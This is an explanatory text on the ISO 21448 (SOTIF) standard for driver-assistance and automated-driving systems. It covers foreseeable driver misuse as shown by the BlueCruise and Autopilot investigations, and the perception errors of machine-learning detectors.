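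The diagram is a limited guide to progress. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, so developers have to estimate their risk statistically. The size of an area is also a poor measure of risk, because one common scenario can cause more injuries than a thousand rare ones. Modifications can also create new hazardous scenarios. If the engineers solve the sign problem by requiring confirmation from the radar, some scenarios with stationary vehicles that the radar filters out will move from area 1 to area 3 and stay there until someone discovers them.

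### The workflow from specification to field monitoring

Clauses 5 to 13 turn this aim into a series of activities. The table applies them to the AEB system.

| Clause | Activity | AEB example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the function | Engineers set the speed range and braking strength and record the known limits of the sensors |
| 6 | Identify hazards, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria | They identify unneeded braking and decide how much risk from it is acceptable |
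| 7 | Find potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions | They find that some signs on bends look like vans to the software |
| 8 | Modify the function | They improve the recognition software |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | They choose the tests and set targets for them |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | They test the car with such signs in simulation and on a track |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | They drive long distances on public roads to find new problems |
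| 12 | Evaluate whether the function is safe enough | They review the evidence and recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Monitor the function in use | They collect and investigate reports of unneeded braking |

Engineers repeat the sequence because a modified function needs a new analysis. After clause 8, they return to clause 5, update the specification and look for hazards again. They also go back to clause 8 if the tests show too much risk. Reports from the field can restart the work years after release, and the manufacturer can also use them to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

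In clause 6, engineers use the same guide words as in a HARA to look for departures from the intended behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that the team must ask whether the specified behaviour is itself safe. ISO 26262 leaves this question out, so it did not cover the cars programmed to roll through stop signs. The search for hazards also extends beyond the operational design domain, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

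Clause 7 then covers the search for causes. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) tried out the 2019 version of the method on a level 3 highway system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for NHTSA. They listed potential triggers separately for the camera, the radar, satellite positioning and maps, each main algorithm, and the driver. The driver has a list because foreseeable misuse can also be a trigger or prevent someone from regaining control.

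At the end of clause 7, the team decides whether the function can go on to testing without further changes. Putze and colleagues quote two conditions. The remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario can remain that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The second condition matters because the average risk can be low even when the risk to one group is high. For example, an AEB system could meet a criterion for all accidents together and still regularly fail to detect people in wheelchairs.

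Suppliers often have to do their SOTIF work before they know which car their product will go into. ISO lets them develop the product as a *SOTIF-related element out of context*. The supplier of the AEB camera would assume a certain vehicle and use, and document these assumptions along with the triggers and insufficiencies it has found. The carmaker must then check whether the assumptions hold for its vehicle, as Conrad and Schildbach explain. They analysed their own planner this way, assuming that it always receives a fully accurate map and a complete list of surrounding objects, which no real perception system can guarantee.

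Little of the SOTIF standard is binding. Putze and colleagues found that "shall" statements appear only in each clause's short list of objectives, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require companies to quantify risk. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply after analyses of very different depth.

### Severity and controllability without an ASIL

Clause 6 uses the severity and controllability classes of ISO 26262, but the team checks only whether either class is zero, meaning that the hazard is harmless or generally controllable. If this is true of every hazard that a behaviour can lead to, the team documents its evidence and drops the behaviour from the analysis. Otherwise, it has to set an acceptance criterion and look for causes. Unneeded AEB braking requires both steps, and at this stage it makes no difference whether an analyst would rate its severity S2 or S3.

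Engineers don't use exposure in this decision, though they may use it later to work out how much testing they need. ISO also introduces *occurrence*, the probability of meeting a triggering condition while the function is in use. In the AEB case, exposure is how often another vehicle is close behind, and occurrence is how often the car passes a sign that looks like a van.

As a result, ISO 21448 can require work on hazards that receive no ASIL. Any hazard rated S1 and C1 is QM under ISO 26262, however often the situation arises, but it still meets the SOTIF criteria for further assessment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If its perception software misclassifies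 a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation QM in the HARA, because the driver remains responsible. In the SOTIF analysis, they rated the hazard S2 and C2, so it needed further assessment.

The example supports the warning that a QM rating does not settle the SOTIF question, but the rating is debatable. With S2 and C2, the ISO 26262 table gives QM only for the two lowest exposure classes. A driver's responsibility for the car lowers the rating only if it makes the situation easier to control, and the analysts had already accounted for controllability by choosing C2.

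ISO gives no general reason for leaving out exposure and the finer grades, and Putze and colleagues consider the omission a step backward from ISO 26262. They also find the two zero classes inconsistent, because "controllable in general" allows for an occasional accident while "no resulting harm" allows for none. Strictly speaking, ISO's own definition of a hazard rules out zero severity.

A plausible reason for doing without ASILs is that even the strictest ASIL D measures against coding errors and hardware failures would not help the camera software distinguish signs from vans. Under ISO 21448, how much developers must do depends on the acceptance criterion and the evidence needed to show that the function meets it. This does not explain why ISO 21448 also drops the finer grades, which could have helped teams decide which hazards to work on first.

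### Ways to change the function

Clause 8 describes several kinds of modification for reducing a risk that is too high. The most direct is to improve the system with better sensors, better algorithms or more sources of information. Fu and colleagues mention using detailed maps to help a car locate its lane and combining radar with a camera to reduce the number of missed objects. For the sign on the bend, the AEB system could use a map of large signs and require stronger evidence at that location.

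Engineers can also accept that an element will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system accordingly. Balu and colleagues cite a requirement of this type for Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Under this requirement, degraded camera-based tracking in moderate rain must not lead to a wrong estimate of the state of other vehicles or obstacles. The camera stays the same, so another element, such as the radar, has to compensate for the degraded tracking.

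A second option is to restrict the function. The manufacturer can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, lower the maximum speed or limit how strongly the function may intervene. As an example of how to set such a limit for a lane-keeping assistant, ISO compares the push from an unwanted steering intervention with that of a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. For AEB, the designers could limit braking to half a second unless the radar confirms the obstacle. In the earlier calculation, the car would then slow to 106 km/h instead of 62, but it would also brake too little for a real van that only the camera had detected.

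Restrictions make a function less useful, and they work only if the car can detect when they apply. Qualcomm's hands-off system was already restricted to suitable highways, and the hazard arose because the perception software misjudged the road. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore added a requirement for diverse sensing methods to keep the car within its domain.

The third option is to hand control to the driver. This hardly applies to AEB, which intervenes because the driver has not reacted. A handover is possible at level 3, but Fu and colleagues warn that the driver may not have enough time to take over. If ice blocks a sensor on a level 4 car, the car may have to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. ISO describes this condition as the SOTIF counterpart of the safe state in ISO 26262.

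Fu and colleagues propose handing control to another computer instead of a person. Several complete driving systems would run side by side, each checking the others' plans and perception of the road, and control would go to the one least likely to be wrong at that moment. They compared three existing systems, including Apollo, in the same simulated scenario and concluded that even an advanced system has weaknesses that a timely switch to a less advanced one could offset. The simulation was open-loop, so the systems' decisions did not affect the car's movement, and it did not test whether switching would be safe in a moving car.

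## How foreseeable misuse enters the analysis

Several modifications in clause 8 depend on how people behave. A restriction to highways works only if the driver respects it or the car enforces it, and a level 2 system needs a driver who watches the road. Many drivers don't respect such restrictions or watch the road, so ISO 21448 also covers the ways people can be expected to misuse a function.

### Direct and indirect misuse

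ISO defines misuse as usage "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". This includes honest mistakes, and ISO mentions overconfidence in the system as a possible cause.

*Direct misuse* can itself set off hazardous behaviour. The driver in version three of the AEB example commits direct misuse by switching on a highway function in a city. ISO treats direct misuse as a potential triggering condition, like the low sun on the road sign. Often it is only part of the trigger, as when the highway function follows a city street for several minutes without trouble and becomes dangerous only when the car reaches a stop sign.

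*Indirect misuse* makes the consequences worse without changing what the function does. If a level 2 car drifts out of its lane while the driver is asleep, the driver did not cause the drift but cannot correct it, so controllability falls. A passenger who unbuckles while the car drives itself makes an injury more severe.

Direct misuse belongs in the search for triggers under clause 7. Engineers consider indirect misuse together with each hazardous behaviour when they identify hazardous events. For example, if they assume an alert driver, they may rate a slow drift "controllable in general" and drop it from the analysis, but they cannot justify that rating for a driver who is asleep.

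The labels "direct misuse" and "indirect misuse" describe what the person does, whether or not the car prevents it. Trying to activate a function outside its operational design domain is direct misuse even if the car checks its location and blocks the activation. Sleeping is indirect misuse even if a cabin camera detects it at once. A team therefore has to keep a scenario on its list even when a countermeasure exists, and show that the countermeasure works.

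### Feature abuse

The standard does not cover *feature abuse*, ISO's 2019 term for intentional alterations to the system's operation, which would include rewiring a sensor. The 2022 scope clause excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", and the definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations and any use intended to cause harm.

Abuse is probably best read as trying to defeat the system. Read literally, the newer wording could exclude a driver who knowingly reads messages in a level 2 car, but ISO's examples of direct misuse include activating a system outside the domain given in the user manual, which can be just as deliberate.

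Even on that reading, some cases are hard to place. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to the US transportation secretary. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. Most people who wear sunglasses while driving do not intend to interfere, but a camera cannot detect intent, and engineers have to deal with hidden eyes in either case.

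### How the 2022 edition changed the place of misuse

The 2019 definition of SOTIF mentioned two sources of hazards, functional insufficiencies and "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons", but the 2022 definition mentions only functional insufficiencies. Direct misuse remains in the model as a trigger. Indirect misuse is now covered by the definition of an insufficiency, which includes any gap or limit that leaves the system unable to prevent such misuse, or to detect and mitigate it.

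Suppose a level 2 car leaves its lane while the driver is reading a phone. Under the 2019 wording, a team could record the driver's inattention as a separate cause, but the 2022 wording also requires the team to ask why the car neither prevented nor detected the inattention.

ISO's table of causes is less consistent. In 2019, ISO grouped misuse with confusing interfaces as a cause within the system. In 2022, it moved misuse to the external factors but kept poor interface design under the system. It also added "user inattentiveness" as an example of what poor interface design can produce. The same distracted driver can therefore count as an external factor or as a result of poor interface design.

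The change gives developers more to analyse, but it does not shift legal liability from drivers to manufacturers, which is a matter for the law. The car also does not have to catch every lapse by the driver, since the standard allows a reasonable remaining risk.

### Two insufficiencies and two triggers

ISO illustrates the new model with a level 2 highway assistant that has a camera for monitoring the driver. In the example, the car follows a wrong trajectory while the driver is inattentive, and the camera doesn't detect the inattention. ISO doesn't name specific triggers for the wrong trajectory or the missed detection, but low sun could trigger both.

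| | Steering the car | Monitoring the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The front camera loses the lane markings in glare | The cabin camera cannot follow eyes behind dark lenses |
| Triggering condition | Low sun on a wet road | The driver is wearing sunglasses |
| Result | The car steers out of its lane | The car does not notice that the driver is looking at a phone |

Harm requires both insufficiencies, both triggers and the inattentive driver. An attentive driver would correct the steering, and a better cabin camera might alert an inattentive one in time.

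Suppose the car steers wrongly once in 10,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 30% of the time, and the driver-monitoring camera misses one lapse in ten. If these events are independent, they coincide about three times in a million hours. In this example they are not independent, because the low sun that dazzles the front camera also leads drivers to put on sunglasses, which can hide their eyes from the monitoring camera.

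Trust in the system also links wrong steering to driver inattention. If an update makes wrong steering ten times rarer, drivers may come to rely on the car and be inattentive 60% of the time, up from 30%. The risk then falls by a factor of five instead of ten.

### The BlueCruise crashes

A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, closely resembled ISO's example. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 120 km/h at night while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system, controlled its steering and speed. It hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, analysed this crash and a similar one in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*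 (2026).

The car failed to slow down partly because of a design choice. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not brake for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never seen moving. Ford wanted to avoid braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. This is the same problem as with the road sign, and Ford's solution means that the system ignores some real cars. AEB is a separate function, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to respond with enough confidence in such conditions.

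The second insufficiency was in the driver monitoring. The system counted a driver as distracted only after five seconds of continuously looking away, during which a car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres. A brief glance at the road restarted the timer. The driver in San Antonio had looked away repeatedly, probably at the navigation display, with only minimal glances ahead.

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45. NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and likely using a phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight.

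Ford responded that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to Collision Repair Mag. This may be true, but it does not settle the SOTIF question of whether the monitoring was good enough.

### Finding misuse scenarios before drivers do

The 2019 specification has an annex on deriving misuse scenarios, and the 2022 standard has a subclause on analysing both kinds of misuse. A team can proceed much as it does in a HARA, by listing what the driver is supposed to do and applying guide words to each task. For a level 2 highway assistant, part of the result might look like this:

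| Driver's task | Guide word | Misuse scenario | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the function only on highways | Elsewhere | The driver switches it on in a city | Overtrust after months without trouble |
| Watch the road | No | The driver falls asleep | Fatigue, with little to do |
| Respond to a reminder | In part | The driver nudges the wheel without looking up | Habit |
| Know whether the function is on | Wrong | The driver believes the car is steering when it is not | Mode confusion |

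*Overtrust* means relying on a function more than its abilities justify. It can develop even when no one has misled drivers about the function, because drivers who see it work almost every day have little reason to expect a mistake.

*Mode confusion* is a wrong belief about which functions are switched on. ISO gives the example of a driver who thinks a function is active when it is off, and says this can lead directly to a hazard. The case fits neither kind of misuse well, because a function that is off is not controlling the car. ISO mentions it in connection with the driver's understanding of the system and its interface.

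Identifying the cause of the misuse helps the team choose a countermeasure. A camera that checks the driver's eyes may limit the effects of overtrust, but the driver described in the last row of the table may be looking straight ahead. That driver needs an unmistakable signal that the steering has switched off.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. In an engineering analysis that ran from June 2022 to April 2024 (EA22-002), NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the results.

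NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. They excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. NHTSA did not use ISO's categories, but the groups correspond roughly to them.

| What happened | Crashes | Closest category |
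|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or mitigate the crash | 211 | Indirect misuse |
| The car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the steering function | 111 | Mode confusion, if the driver did not notice |
| The car left the road in low traction, such as on a wet surface | 145 | Direct misuse, where conditions were outside Tesla's recommendations |

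NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. In 78 incidents, drivers had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers' attention and the confidence drivers gained from a system that was easy to engage and took over much of the driving.

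These numbers cannot show whether Autopilot crashed more often than other systems, because they are counts and not rates per kilometre. Comparing manufacturers by their reports is also unreliable. Tesla submitted about 85% of all level 2 crash reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but NTSB suggested that differences in reporting explain part of that share. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data the cars sent automatically, while Ford's data-transmission programs were not designed to detect such crashes.

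On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for about two million cars. In its defect report, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". No part was broken, so this was a SOTIF problem, which the recall treated as a safety defect. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks for use outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, and suspended drivers from the steering function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

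Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether the update works. NHTSA already had doubts about that in April 2024, when it opened a follow-up inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion yet.

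The more recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that can also obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a probe into 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated another probe, covering 3.2 million cars, over concern that FSD may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. Both probes start with the system's behavior rather than the driver's, but they are also relevant to misuse because a driver who is not watching cannot correct a car that runs a red light.

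Some drivers appear to have remained inattentive since the recall. Krishnamoorthi's letter of September 2026 cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos do not show how common this is, and crash reports are also hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them.

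Manufacturers must report any qualifying crash that happens within 30 seconds of level 2 use, so a report that Autopilot was in use does not establish that it was controlling the car at impact. In one fatal crash into a Texas home, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

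### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied how drivers behave over weeks of use. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

At that time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added one tone and later two. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

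The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. For around half of the reminders, they had a hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 reminders escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first and fourth week, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The videos showed that drivers were increasingly looking away or doing other things in the seconds around the reminders, so the drop in escalations does not show that they were paying more attention. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop the alert.

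The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and did not measure crashes. Tesla has since begun to use a cabin camera to monitor drivers, so nudging the wheel may no longer be enough. But drivers could adapt in the same way to other kinds of monitoring, such as the BlueCruise timer, which restarted after a brief glance at the road.

In a second study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with a level 2 system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Three groups of volunteers used different software versions, and the group with updated attention reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. IIHS had recruited that group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, so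 this figure does not prove that the update failed.

### Monitoring, limits and names

In March 2024, IIHS published ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, with one rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or hold a phone-sized foam block. Because ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, the tests that simulate deliberate evasion may go further than the standard requires.

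IIHS also set time limits that start when the system detects that the driver is not looking at the road or is not ready to steer. Within 10 seconds, the system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow the car, and it should be slowing the car by 35 seconds. Slowing down in traffic can be hazardous, so IIHS also expects the car to call for help.

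No system passed every monitoring test. Ford's came close and met all the requirements for reminders, but the Mach-E still received a poor rating overall. The reminder tests had the driver look away continuously, so they would not have revealed the weakness that NTSB found with repeated short glances. The ratings describe cars from early 2024, with Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall, and manufacturers may have updated their systems since.

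A system can limit when it activates without detecting what the driver is looking at. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, which prevents the direct misuse of version three. For indirect misuse, IIHS expects a system not to start if the driver is unbelted or has switched off AEB. But drivers could use BlueCruise with AEB off, set a speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit, and drive hands-free in work zones with reduced speed limits.

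A function's name can also influence what drivers expect of it. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading in Tesla's marketing (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to comply (Electrek, 2026). Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving Capability" to make clear that drivers must supervise. A modest name is probably not enough by itself to keep drivers attentive, since Volvo's drivers were also more distracted with a system called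 Pilot Assist.

### Whether telling drivers to watch is enough

Manufacturers argue that they tell drivers to pay attention. Tesla has said that Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Ford tells owners in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The argument has some force, since no monitoring system can read a driver's thoughts, and the driver in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding. In both BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed shortcomings in Ford's systems only as contributing factors.

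The counterargument is that instructions cannot make a person good at supervising a machine that rarely needs correction. The drivers in the Autopilot study had received an hour and a half of training and still became less attentive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers learn from a system that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel. Instructions can also be incomplete. Ford's manual omitted that the cruise control would not brake for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so even a careful reader could have expected it to brake.

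ISO 21448 supports the counterargument where the misuse is foreseeable, and after these studies and investigations a manufacturer could hardly call inattention at level 2 unforeseeable. But the standard's definitions do not specify how many seconds a driver may look away or how many lapses a camera may miss. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also recommended that Ford's systems add up short distractions over time and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Shepardson reported that Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

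How much misuse is tolerable also depends on how much the function improves safety. If level 2 systems prevented many crashes, a manufacturer could argue that some remaining misuse was acceptable. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quotes Jessica Jermakian of IIHS, who said in June 2026 that the institute's data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control with lane centering. The article reports that front crash prevention systems, which include AEB, halve front-to-rear collisions.

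## How machine-learning functions misread a situation

Supervision matters because the function makes mistakes, many of which come from machine-learning software. A *comprehension failure* occurs when a function without any fault misinterprets its situation and acts on the error. The term resembles wording in the 2019 SOTIF text, which ISO later reworded.

### From "comprehend" to "perceive"

In 2019, ISO gave two examples of limitations that can make a fault-free system dangerous: the inability "to correctly comprehend the situation" and a lack of robustness when the sensor input or the environment varies.

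The same document distinguished a scene from a situation. A *scene* is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the road, objects and people. A *situation* is what a function selects from the scene and adds to it in pursuit of its goals, so ISO called it "always subjective". A function can represent the scene accurately and still misread the situation, for example by detecting a ball rolling into the street and measuring its speed correctly but not predicting that a child may follow.

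The 2022 text no longer uses "comprehend" in this passage. It now lists three example causes: a function that cannot perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness, and unexpected behaviour due to the decision-making algorithm or "divergent human expectations". It adds that these factors are relevant "in particular" to machine learning, whereas the 2019 text mentioned machine learning only under the first example. The guidance on training moved from an annex on "off-line training" in 2019 to a section on "Implications for Machine Learning", which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists as Annex D.2.

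The new wording follows the division into sensing and planning, so it helps a team decide where to look for a cause. It is less helpful for the ball and the child, because predicting what other people will do comes between sensing and planning, and the 2022 list has no separate entry for it.

### Why a trained model strains ISO 26262

ISO 26262 arranges software development in a V. On the left side, engineers work down from requirements to architecture to individual units of code. On the right side, they work back up, testing each level against its specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how this scheme, as set out in the standard's first edition, is affected when one of the units is a trained model.

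The first problem is an incomplete specification. Engineers can write "identify pedestrians" and trace that requirement to a hazard, but they cannot write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues suspect that no such rule exists, since people also seem to learn such categories partly from examples. Training images take the place of this rule, but they are always incomplete and often contain too few dangerous cases because those are rare. Engineers can still add partial rules, such as one that discards any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall.

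Code review is also much less useful, because the model's behaviour comes from learned parameters rather than readable rules. Retraining the model, even on the same images, can produce quite different parameters, so an earlier safety analysis may no longer apply.

A trained model also makes errors when its program runs exactly as written. A programmer can eliminate the overflow error in the AEB computer by correcting the variable, but developers release a trained model knowing that it will still make some errors. At 30 camera frames a second, a detector that errs in one frame in a million makes a mistake about every nine hours. Most such mistakes are harmless, but developers have to design the rest of the car to tolerate them.

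Salay and colleagues also counted how many of the techniques in Part 6, the software volume, still applied to machine learning. Part 6 listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for single units. About 40% of those 34, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, had no meaning for a trained model. Others carried over unchanged. Testers can try extreme input values without knowing a unit's internals, and they can inject faults into a network by cutting links or changing its weights. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were for the lower ASILs, which left the largest gap at the higher ASILs, where the requirements are strictest.

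They proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making software easier to understand, without prescribing how to achieve it. For high ASILs, they doubted that better training data alone could make errors rare enough. They recommended running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, so that a disagreement between them would signal a possible mistake. They advised against *end-to-end* systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because these have no stable components to specify and check.

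Some of this has since happened. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, adapted the text for models trained on labelled examples and proposed new requirements where it found gaps. ISO 21448 defined hazards more broadly than malfunctions, a change Salay and colleagues had urged for ISO 26262. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety, has clauses on explainability and on vague specifications in complex environments. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, concentrates on machine learning.

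The industry has moved toward end-to-end systems despite the advice against them. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in 2025, who repeatedly described this shift. They also found that written requirements fall behind the software. Each retraining can change what a model does, so documents that nobody updates describe an earlier version. Testing also falls behind when updates arrive faster than teams can check them. A new sensor can have a similar effect, since engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors. The 16 interviews were mostly from the Swedish car industry and cannot show how common these problems are.

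*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning gets too much of the blame. It responds to Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" (the V-model of development) by arguing that the open road breaks it too, because developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever kind of software they use. The paper lists three problems as specific to AI: nobody can follow a model's inner workings, a slight change in the input can change the output a lot, and everything depends on the training data.

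A team writing rules by hand would probably have just as much trouble defining a pedestrian as a team training a model. But when a hand-written rule causes a mistake, engineers can usually find that rule and change it alone. To correct a trained model, they can add examples and train it again, though they then have to check that nothing else has become worse.

### Missed, misclassified and unfamiliar objects

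A typical detector proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a chosen threshold. A car half hidden by a hedge may get a score of 0.3, and if the threshold is 0.5, the planner never receives that detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would keep the car but let through more shadows and signs mistaken for cars.

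In a misclassification, the detector finds the object but gives the wrong category the highest score. When two categories score nearly the same, a slightly different angle or a passing reflection can reverse their order, and the same object's label may then change several times a second. Confusing a pedestrian with a vehicle can matter, unlike most confusion between vans and trucks, because the planner predicts that vehicles will follow the lane and pedestrians will cross it.

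Objects that were absent from the training data cause a different problem. Many classifiers can only distribute their confidence among the categories they have learned. Suppose a model knows vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and gives a mattress lying on the road raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. A common formula, *softmax*, turns raw scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total:

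e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

The classifier labels the mattress "vehicle, 94%". This score means only that the mattress resembles the training examples of vehicles more than those of pedestrians or bicycles, not that there is a 94% chance it is a vehicle.

Such *overconfidence* is dangerous because the rest of the system relies on the score. If the radar and the camera disagree, the software may follow the camera because of its 94% score. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but they must then decide how the planner should treat something that could be a plastic bag or a child.

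Another remedy is to train several networks and compare their outputs, which may match on familiar objects and differ on unfamiliar ones. This works less well if all the networks were trained on the same images, because they can then have the same gaps in what they learned.

### How distance and rain affect a lidar detector

A familiar object can become hard to recognise when conditions change. A distant car returns fewer laser points than a near one, and rain adds droplets in the air and water on the road. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether a safeguard against wrong detections still works under such changes.

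The study used two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, in which people had marked the cars in lidar recordings. For each dataset, it trained four networks of the same design from different random starting values. When at least three of the four placed a box around the same object, the software merged the boxes into one detection. A detection counted as wrong if its box did not overlap a marked car closely enough.

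Patel and Jung measured uncertainty in two ways. One measure rises as the boxes from the four networks overlap less. The other is 1 minus the average confidence, counting the confidence of any network that found nothing as 0. If the four confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.15. If the last network misses the car, the uncertainty rises to 0.35.

The safeguard rejects every detection above an uncertainty threshold. Patel and Jung chose thresholds to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in a frame below a limit, for example 1%. They chose each threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged under another, such as rain. Before any rejection, the detectors already made a larger share of errors under the harder conditions:

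| Change of condition | Share of wrong detections before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% | 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% | 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% | 42% |

The results for rain show how a common quality score can miss the problem. With a threshold chosen for a looser limit of 10%, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. Yet the uncertainty measure separated right from wrong detections about as well in rain, scoring 0.856 compared with 0.844 in clear weather, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

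Only the thresholds transferred from nuScenes to KITTI consistently failed to meet the 1% limit, and that transfer also involved a different sensor and a separately trained detector. Where a transferred threshold did meet the limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would have received few ghost cars but would also have missed most of the real cars that the networks had found.

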